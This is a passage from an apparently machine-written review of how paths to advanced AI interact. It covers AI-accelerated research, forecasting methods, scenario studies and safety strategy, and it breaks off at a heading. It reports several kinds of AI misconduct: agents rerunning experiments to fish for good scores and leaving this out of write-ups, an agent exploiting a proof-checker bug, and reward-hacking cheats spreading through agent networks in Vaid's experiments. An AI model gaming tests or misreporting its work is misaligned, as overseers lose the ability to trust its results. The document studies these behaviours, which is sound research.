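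Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar argument with a factor of 2 to 3, and estimates how much research labour that would take. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter about equally. On that assumption, progress grows with the square root of labour if computing stays the same, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

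The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but neither was measured. Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula, and METR's 2025 experiment showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research computing probably didn't stay the same. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

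software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research computing also doubles, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. That estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives, because the company hasn't published the relevant figures. METR's point about training computation doesn't settle the question either, because the chips used to test ideas aren't necessarily the ones used to train the final model.

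Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If AI made researchers faster, the company then bought them more chips, and the chips led to discoveries, those discoveries needed both the AI and the chips, so no percentage divides the credit cleanly. The disagreement still matters for forecasts, because on Tadepalli's account the acceleration would fade if research chips ran short, however good the agents became.

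Other kinds of work could limit progress in the same way. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where researchers' other work is a strict bottleneck on coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. If that other work used to take half their time, even instant coding could at most double their output. To find such limits, Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

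### The method that agents failed to find

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project alone, rather than just speed up human researchers. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced the technique, to invent something comparable. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

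Neither came close to the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. Over similar running times, and excluding the gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments, it achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models had rerun their experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

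The researchers also tried newer models that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several bad results. Knowing the idea wasn't enough, so carrying out research seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with ideas. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports another test, in which five models with 12 hours and access to powerful chips fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges.

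The Epoch test sets a hard standard. It uses one task and compares AI with a human technique that worked well enough to publish. Many human teams given the same chips would also have failed to find that technique, so a fairer comparison would include their failures.

The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible, because AI can make a researcher much faster without being able to finish a project alone. METR looked at a company where people direct the agents, choose among their ideas and throw out bad results, while Epoch AI tested agents without human help. If both findings are right, recursive improvement has begun, but at present it depends on augmentation. It is unclear how long that will remain true, since METR's evidence includes unreleased models and Epoch AI had to use public ones.

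Finding good tests is a problem for AI collectives too, because more agents speed up research only if someone or something can tell real discoveries from fake ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents denounced the cheating and organized a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

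### Does the loop close?

Once found, a better algorithm clearly makes AI cheaper, and this link is the best measured of all. The computing needed to match the leading image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score with a language model has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one study and 13 in another, although price competition explains some of that.

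Developers may not use the savings for the next model. They could serve more customers instead, or the next generation might need so much more computing that the savings disappear. But customers also help pay for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Both figures are above the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware spending that Genewein and colleagues assume, so money doesn't look like the nearest bottleneck if revenue keeps growing like this.

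The full loop speeds up only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research each further improvement requires. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months and doubles the amount of research that AI can do, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. That doubling then takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, the one after it takes 6.75, and so on. The whole series adds up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it is the origin of the word "singularity" in debates about AI. No real process can follow such a curve to the end, because experiments take time and the supply of chips is limited.

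If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. The loop then slows down, even though AI does more research every year. To predict an explosion, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly the research gets harder, as well as that AI contributes to it. But METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress.

### General intelligence in pieces

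In Genewein and colleagues' collectives, each agent is as capable as a person. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a collective that forms earlier. In their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence appears in a group of limited agents with complementary skills before any single agent has it. They think safety researchers have paid this possibility far less attention than the arrival of one all-purpose system.

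One agent might be excellent at reading contracts, while another writes software and a third runs laboratory robots. None of them could start a drug company alone, but together, with some way to find and pay each other, they might be able to do most of the work of starting one. Such a group resembles Drexler's network of AI services, except that the group as a whole would count as an AGI. It would also be harder to say when AGI arrived, because no developer would have built or announced it.

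Whether a patchwork of specialists can compete with one general model depends largely on how well the specialists hand over work. A general model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step job 54% of the time. If specialists get each step right 99.5% of the time, but each step also needs a handover that succeeds 98% of the time, they complete the job (0.995 × 0.98)²⁰, or 60%, of the time. If handovers succeed only 97% of the time, that rate falls to 49% and the general model does better, because the specialists lose more in handovers than they gain in skill.

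The hypothesis is plausible, but recent developments don't especially favour it. Companies have mostly improved general models and then assigned roles to copies of them, as Sumner did in using up to 64 copies of Claude to rewrite Bun. Those copies had different jobs but the same strengths and blind spots. If single models keep improving this quickly, one of them may reach AGI before a patchwork does. If their progress levelled off, the hypothesis would become more likely, because cheap agents would keep multiplying and companies would have more reason to combine different ones.

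### One dominant system, or many?

Routes to more capable AI that strengthen each other will tend to remain in use together. A developer with huge amounts of computing power still gains from better algorithms, and the reverse is also true. But one company could own the best version of everything these routes produce, so a variety of routes doesn't guarantee a variety of AI systems.

A small model shows when a leader pulls away. Let x and y be the capabilities of two developers' systems. Each grows at a basic rate r, plus an amount s for each unit of its own capability and c for each unit of its rival's:

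x′/x = r + sx + cy

y′/y = r + sy + cx

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the logarithm of x/y changes:

(s − c)(x − y)

If s is larger than c, AI helps its owner more than its rival, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If s equals c, the ratio between the two developers' capabilities stays the same, however fast both improve. If c is larger, the follower catches up, perhaps because copying a discovery is easier than making it. Whether strong reinforcement produces a single winner therefore depends on how much of the benefit stays with the developer that produced it.

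The evidence on that is mixed. Early in 2026, the best freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, so a lot of progress was reaching rivals. But companies now use unreleased models for their own research, which keeps some of the benefit inside. Anthropic said its redactions in the METR assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its methods would help its rivals. The more AI research relies on unreleased models and methods, the larger s becomes compared with c.

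Bottlenecks can narrow or widen the gap between developers. If every leading developer is waiting for the same slow experiments, a lead in ideas matters less and the others have time to catch up. If chips are the bottleneck and one developer has most of them, it may dominate even with ordinary algorithms.

Variety inside a collective depends on specialization. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather to survive. Each specialist in an economy frees others to specialize, which creates room for still more kinds of work. AI agents could specialize in the same way if training for one field made them clearly better at it than a general model. But identical agents, unlike people, can share what they learn directly by combining the changes to their networks, while agents with different designs have to explain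 things to each other. If that advantage outweighs the gains from specializing, a collective of a million agents could consist entirely of copies of one model.

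## How can a forecast or scenario include interactions between paths?

The equations in earlier sections represent an interaction as a number, such as the harm one technology does to another. For most AI paths, nobody has measured that number, so forecasters who want to include interactions have to collect and combine expert judgements. They can look for developments that can't occur together (morphological analysis), estimate how each development changes the chance of the others (cross-impact analysis), or ask what will happen if a particular event comes first (conditional forecasting).

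### Which developments can occur together?

Morphological analysis starts with a list of uncertain factors and the possible values of each. The analyst combines the values in every possible way and then removes the inconsistent combinations.

Suppose a forecaster chooses three factors: the longest job that agents can do reliably (an hour, a day or a week), whether the law allows only tools, and whether tools or agents do most of the work that people give to AI. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The forecaster judges that agents limited to hour-long jobs couldn't do most of the work, which removes two combinations. Agents also can't do most of the work if the law forbids them, which removes three. One combination is in both groups, so four are removed and eight remain.

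Real problems can produce far too many combinations to read through. Seven factors with six values each produce 279,936, as Ritchey (2022) points out in *General Morphological Analysis*. Analysts therefore compare the values two at a time, which takes only 756 judgements. Discarding every combination that contains a clashing pair can eliminate 90% or even 99% of them. A pair may clash because it is illogical or because the evidence makes it very unlikely. Analysts sometimes also exclude a pair because they consider it unacceptable, but Ritchey advises them to do this with care and to label such exclusions clearly.

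The method tests only whether two developments are compatible, not which one influences the other. If reliable agents halved the chance of a tool-only law, both could still happen, so the combination would stay on the list as though the two were unrelated. An interaction affects the result only if it is strong enough to rule out a combination.

### A worked cross-impact example

Cross-impact analysis can represent weaker interactions. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first used it in a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum, according to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994). Each card described a future event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If the event happened, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of the other events.

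In a serious study, experts first estimate the probability of each event. Then, for each pair of events, they estimate how probable one would be if the other occurred. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.6 to AI agents being able to do week-long jobs reliably by some date, and 0.2 to the government adopting a tool-only mandate, a law that lets AI advise but not act. If the two events are independent, the probability that both occur is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

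Now suppose the experts expect companies that rely on agents to lobby against the mandate, which lowers its chance to 0.1 if agents arrive. Both events then occur with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The overall chance of a mandate is still 0.2, so its chance without such agents, q, has to satisfy:

0.2 = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × q

This gives q = 0.35. An expert who thinks a mandate is unlikely whether or not agents arrive has to change one of the earlier estimates.

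| Assumption | Agents and mandate | Agents only | Mandate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 12% | 48% | 8% | 32% |
| Agents lower the mandate's chance to 10% | 6% | 54% | 14% | 26% |
| Agents raise the mandate's chance to 30% | 18% | 42% | 2% | 38% |

All three rows have the same individual forecasts, 60% for agents and 20% for a mandate, so even excellent separate forecasts couldn't show the interaction. The interaction matters a lot to anyone who wants the mandate as protection, because 70% of the futures with a mandate in the second row have no week-long agents for it to restrain, compared with only 10% in the third row.

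The two individual forecasts also limit what the experts can consistently believe about the interaction. The chance of a mandate if agents arrive can't be above 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, because the futures with both events can't outnumber the futures with a mandate. An expert who thinks a backlash against agents would raise that chance to 0.5 must therefore raise the overall chance of a mandate to at least 0.3. Gordon considers finding such inconsistencies one of the main benefits of the exercise.

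The experts also have to agree on what the 0.2 means. In this example it is the overall chance of a mandate, which already allows for the possibility of agents. Some studies instead ask for the chance of each event assuming the others don't happen. If 0.2 were the chance of a mandate without agents, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14.

### A conditional probability is not always an effect

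In the second row of the table, agents arrive in 6 of the 20 percentage points with a mandate, so the chance of agents given a mandate is 30%, half the original estimate. It would be 30% even if the mandate did nothing to slow developers, because the arrival of agents makes a mandate less likely. To find out whether paths interact, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how likely agents would be if the government imposed a mandate.

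Confusing the two can distort the results. Studies with many events usually rely on a computer program that picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others, and moves on to the next event. The program repeats this process many times and counts the outcomes. Suppose an expert believes that the mandate wouldn't affect agents and so leaves their chance at 60%. Both events then happen in 6% of the runs that begin with agents and 12% of the runs that begin with the mandate. The average across all runs is about 9%, which doesn't match either judgement.

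The same problem appears in the sample matrix that Gordon uses to explain the method. Event 1 raises the chance of event 3 from 75% to 85%, but event 3 lowers the chance of event 1 from 25% to 15%. These can't both be right as conditional probabilities, because the first implies that the two events occur together 21% of the time and the second implies 11%. They do make sense as effects, since they describe a predator-prey interaction. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) already had misgivings about how analysts handled these probabilities. They calculated bounds on the chance that several events occur together, which could replace the random runs.

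### Asking forecasters what would happen if

A conditional forecasting question covers one interaction at a time. The organizer chooses an event, defines it precisely, and asks forecasters how likely an outcome is if the event happens and if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is an estimate of how closely the event and the outcome are linked.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this at a two-day workshop in 2023. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. About 20 participants discussed what could lead to each scenario and then made forecasts, with an average of five or six people per question.

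One set of questions was about AI agents that improve themselves by rewriting the software around their language model. Participants gave this kind of self-improvement a 90% chance if the government didn't restrict how such programs could call a model, and 67% if it did. They gave the restrictions a 7% chance by 2027. These forecasts imply an overall chance of 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%. A campaign that raised the chance of restrictions by ten percentage points would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points.

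Nobody can score the 67% forecast if the restrictions don't happen, and the participants estimated a 93% chance that they wouldn't. Forecasters can therefore rarely check their answers to conditional questions about unlikely events, even though those may be the answers a planner most wants.

Participants also estimated a 30% chance of limits on training computation by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if not. They attributed the difference to the shock of a disaster. But the workshop counted a disaster as a moderate catastrophe only if it led a senior official in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. A government already worried about AI would be more likely both to make such a statement and to limit computation. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore reflect existing concern rather than the effect of the disaster.

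### What recent scenarios include

Since 2025, several organizations have published sets of AI scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Foresight Institute paired its tool scenario with one about d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration). *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025.

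| Exercise | Method | Futures | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Nine yes-or-no factors, then expert feedback | Five, with several endings | Described in the stories |
| GO-Science | Morphological analysis and expert workshops | Five | Described in the stories |
| Foresight Institute | Expert interviews and feedback | Two | Separate futures side by side |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Three factors: capability, control and number of developers | Five | Separate futures side by side |
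| Metaculus workshop | Scenarios and conditional questions | Four | Numbers for a few links |

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. For example, it left out chip supply because chips affect whether AI can automate research, and job losses because they depend on how autonomous AI becomes. Choosing independent factors makes them easier to combine, but it removes many interactions before the analysis begins.

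Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations. The centre describes four rules for removing some of them, such as excluding an arms race in which AI can't automate research. Applied as written, these rules leave 210 combinations. The researchers then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, so the storylines depended heavily on their judgement about which futures differed in important ways. One rule also seems to be coded backwards. The centre says it left out futures in which nobody misuses powerful open models, but the published code removes the ones in which safeguards against misuse fail.

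The stories add back some interactions between paths. In *The Plateau*, progress slows and a fictional leading company bets on one last giant training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and small, cheap AI tools spread. In the other, it produces reliable agents. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, but holds back the software that would turn it into an agent. Volunteers write their own version, and a research group removes the model's safeguards. After a wave of cyberattacks, governments ban the open release of large models, and companies with closed models sell protection against the attacks. In this ending, progress on agents leads to a change in the law that limits which AI people can use.

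A story like this explains how one path could affect another, but not how likely or how large the effect is. The centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. Events can still make a scenario out of date. *The Plateau* has progress levelling off by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up then, so a planner can now give that timeline little weight.

The British scenarios come closer to comparing paths. For the first version, in 2023, GO-Science combined the extremes of five factors in 32 ways, narrowed these to 13, and had experts vote for the final five. In the 2026 update, two scenarios have the same technology, AI that can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but different outcomes for workers. In "Augmented Growth", laws, social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In "Transformation Economy", competition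 leads AI to replace them. GO-Science also says that one scenario could turn into another, so the paths aren't entirely separate.

These scenarios deliberately leave out action by the British government, which is sensible for testing policies but means they don't show how many job losses might lead to a law that changes the technology. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though GO-Science accepts that expensive access, regulation or distrust could prevent it.

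The Foresight Institute's two scenarios run to 2035. According to its *AI Pathways*, the institute worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario, and the questions remain open until 2030. Separate forecasts of milestones can show which scenario is closer to happening, but not whether better tools would help or hinder decentralization. Beatrice Erkers, who co-wrote both scenarios, discusses how to combine them in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode.

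The Canadian workshop's organizers chose scenarios that would draw attention to neglected security risks, so the fact that three of the five involve superintelligence doesn't indicate how likely it is.

Only the Metaculus workshop quantified links between events, and the main links connected policies or disasters to AI. It published no forecasts of how one technical path would affect another. The Canadian, British and Centre for Future Generations exercises did not include brain emulation or human enhancement among their main factors.

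### Stories, combinations and guesses

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone.

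Scenario writers reply that a scenario can be useful without being likely, because its purpose is to test a plan. Early scenario planners at Shell and elsewhere insisted on never using probabilities, as Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*. Leaving them out avoids false precision, but someone with a limited budget still has to decide which futures deserve the most preparation. A reasonable compromise is to give probabilities to broad outcomes and the main links between them, and use the detailed stories only as illustrations.

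Another objection is that cross-impact studies take too much work. A study of n events needs n² − n judgements, one for each effect of one event on another. Ten events need 90, and 40 events, about the most that studies usually include, need 1,560. Some interactions involve three events at once. The Centre for Future Generations needed a rule covering three events because it thought that a clear leader and a narrow American lead over China could coexist only under an international agreement. Forty events form 9,880 sets of three, too many to examine individually.

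Analysts can avoid most of this work by leaving out links with no plausible cause. Eth's map, for example, leaves out the link from neuroscience to AI built from the ground up. Each omission is a judgement, but other researchers can check it more easily than hundreds of separate probabilities.

The most serious objection is that experts may not know how strong the interactions are. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged even their own speed, and judging how one technology will affect another is much harder. Some answers from the 2023 workshop are hard to reconcile. The median forecast was four developers at the frontier when transformative AI arrived, with an upper quartile of seven. But participants also gave at least a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030. The two questions may refer to different years, but the answers probably also differ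 because only a handful of people answered each question.

Forecasters can't remove this uncertainty, but they can check whether it affects a decision. If a research grant looks worthwhile in all three rows of the table of agents and mandates, the planner doesn't need to know which row is correct. If it looks worthwhile only when mandates and agents tend to arrive together, the decision depends on the experts' weakest estimate, and forecasters should tell the planner so.

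### Do scenarios improve forecasts or decisions?

Some evidence suggests scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for Canada's and Japan's futures. As they imagined more ways for each outcome to happen, they raised its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Requiring the probabilities to total no more than 100%, as a cross-impact table does, would catch that particular error.

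Conditional questions have had limited success at explaining disagreements about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI spent many hours looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. The typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Ordinary forecasts of AI progress haven't always been reliable either. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance in an earlier tournament, though most of those questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

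The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is a little stronger. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that it reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. But students working on a business case are in a very different position from governments planning for AI. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government use its scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that the scenarios are in demand and perhaps useful, but not that they lead to better policies.

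On this evidence, scenarios are easier to justify as tests of a plan than as a way of estimating probabilities.

### When people react to the forecast

The interactions discussed so far begin when a technology arrives or a law passes, but people also respond to what they expect. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that researchers should model AI futures as branching social and technical pathways. It mainly criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and politics. In both accounts, each change reinforces the next, and hardly anyone organizes effective resistance.

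Jedlička describes several ways that society could redirect AI. Workers might organize against it while people who depend on it defend it, early choices could lock in one kind of system, and the United States, Europe and China might each adopt AI at a different speed. A society that fears a coming breakthrough could even stop it, which Jedlička includes under the term "social singularity".

Resistance to technology is common in history, so it's fair to criticize a scenario that leaves it out. But resistance doesn't always change the outcome. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and whose direct impact was short-lived. History is a good reason to include a branch for resistance, but it doesn't establish how likely resistance is to change the technology.

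Jedlička acknowledges that the paper doesn't provide a systematic procedure for building scenarios. Cross-impact analysis could supply part of one by treating public expectations as an event. Suppose there is a 50% chance of widespread alarm about agents, and that the chance of a tool-only mandate is 35% with alarm and 5% without it. The overall chance of a mandate is still 20%. Suppose also that the mandate slows developers down, so the chance of reliable week-long agents is 30% with it and 67.5% without it, or 60% overall.

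If alarm affects the chance of agents only through the law, that chance is about 54% with alarm and 66% without it. If publishing the 60% forecast caused the alarm, the forecast would be about six percentage points too high.

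## How do safety priorities change when paths interact?

People who fund AI safety research and policy, which aim to prevent disasters, have to divide their money before they know which forecast is right. Interacting paths make this choice harder, partly because systems that would each be harmless alone can be dangerous when they interact.

### Concentrate on the nearest danger, or spread the effort?

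The main argument for concentrating safety work is that time may be short. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. If the leading company fails to solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend), Jurkovic thinks that in many cases only a pause or a sharp slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe.

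Jurkovic therefore wants people without technical skills to press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California for a law or executive order. Jurkovic thinks technical researchers should mostly develop the measurements that a pause would need and collect evidence of risk, though some should keep working on alignment. Jurkovic believes that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on projects that won't produce useful results in time.

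People who favour spreading safety work across several paths can reply that the forecast may be wrong, and that work on one path affects progress on others, as when emulation research helps neuromorphic AI. They can also argue that making one company's agents safe does little to reduce the risks from other developers' agents, or from many agents working together.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prompted Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that such a swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. So the most urgent danger on the leading path already involves many agents, and the disagreement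 is partly about whether making each agent safe would make the swarm safe.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing risky ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, but the practice is much older. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

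Bostrom also considered the view that people will eventually develop every important technology as long as research continues. *Differential technological development* points out that the order in which technologies arrive would still matter even if this were true. For example, a vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus, rather than a year after it, can save millions of people.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into advice for governments and other funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. A defensive technology limits the harm that another technology does, a safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. Their main example is climate policy, in which governments accelerated low-emission energy to replace fossil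 fuels. For AI, software that repairs security flaws would be defensive, better alignment methods would be safety technologies, and a tool that did an agent's job would be a substitute.

The strategy works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion under a new name. Wind turbines were an unusually easy case, because everyone knew what they would replace and could measure the emissions.

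Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related strategy, d/acc, in a 2023 essay. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against epidemics, without letting a central authority decide who may use them. Bostrom's principle does not specify who should steer development, whereas Buterin worries that a body powerful enough to steer all of AI would be dangerous. But decentralizing AI also makes a future with many interacting agents more likely, so d/acc would need good ways to manage them.

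Critics of both strategies object that protective and risky uses are hard to separate. An agent that finds flaws in software can help its user repair them or exploit them. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could build technologies that work only for defence, which would be ideal but seems hard to do with software. Protection can also move a risk instead of reducing it. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of flood barriers that worsen erosion on neighbouring land.

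By default, AI may worsen the order in which safety and capability advances arrive. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), automated research could speed up safety work less than capability work, because safety is harder to measure. A higher score on a coding test probably reflects real improvement, but a model that stops showing bad behaviour may have learned to hide it.

A more optimistic argument is that faster progress helps defenders in general. *when technology goes bad* observes that people developing harmful technology have to work in secret, while everyone else can look for collaborators openly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts a similar idea into a model. Large organizations use the newest technology for protection, and small groups that might attack get it T years later. If capabilities grow at a rate g, and research is equally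 likely to help either side, the ratio of protective to offensive capability is:

(1 + g)ᵀ

With a 20-year lag, growth of 2% a year gives defenders a ratio of 1.49, and growth of 4% gives them 2.19. If AI immediately gives small groups half of the capabilities they lack, the ratio at 4% growth falls to 1.37, which is lower than the 1.49 at 2% growth without AI.

The model supports faster science if small groups are the main danger. It is much less useful for judging the risk of losing control of AI, because the largest companies would build the most dangerous systems first.

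### Can people lose control if no AI takes over?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system seized power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

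Aligning individual AI systems can't remove the risk of gradual disempowerment, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that did so would fear falling behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. A government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Limits on AI would be hard to maintain, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat limits as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a convincing plan. They suggest starting with measurements, such as AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. Their longer-term ideas include AI delegates that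 represent people's interests at machine speed.

Jedlička complains that such accounts neglect resistance. This isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons it could fail, though they don't estimate how often it would. Their argument also holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work, because the economy would still depend on people if they kept even a few essential tasks.

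*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a many-agent risk and concludes that society would have to manage much of it after companies release their AI, for instance by ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs. AI developers can do little of this work, so funders worried about gradual loss of control would support different people than funders worried about a rogue agent.

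A world that kept AI as a tool would be safer in this respect, but not completely safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how people could lose control to a system that can only give advice, once the advice affects how much they rely on it. There are early signs of unhealthy reliance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that the share of chatbot conversations with moderately vulnerable users had reached about 4% by November 2025. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs rose markedly from June of that year, though this data came from conversations that users had chosen to rate. Severe dependence was still rare. These findings are about individuals and don't show that whole institutions are giving up control.

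### How a cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on how bad behaviour spreads among agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

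Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions and see whether the system had accepted them. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid used ordinary released models without changing their training.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it from cheating. An AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The record had shown them a method that passed the test, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater.

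Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but to only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well if the system had already accepted a cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

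When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again within the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the numbers may not apply to other kinds of work.

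The difference between 7% and 94% is a strong reason to test agents in groups as well as alone. But one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If other developers could train their models to do the same, aligning individual agents would prevent much of the spread. An earlier study of different models found that Claude copied cheats more than the OpenAI model did, so resistance to copying may depend on the model version or the task.

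### Dividing a safety budget

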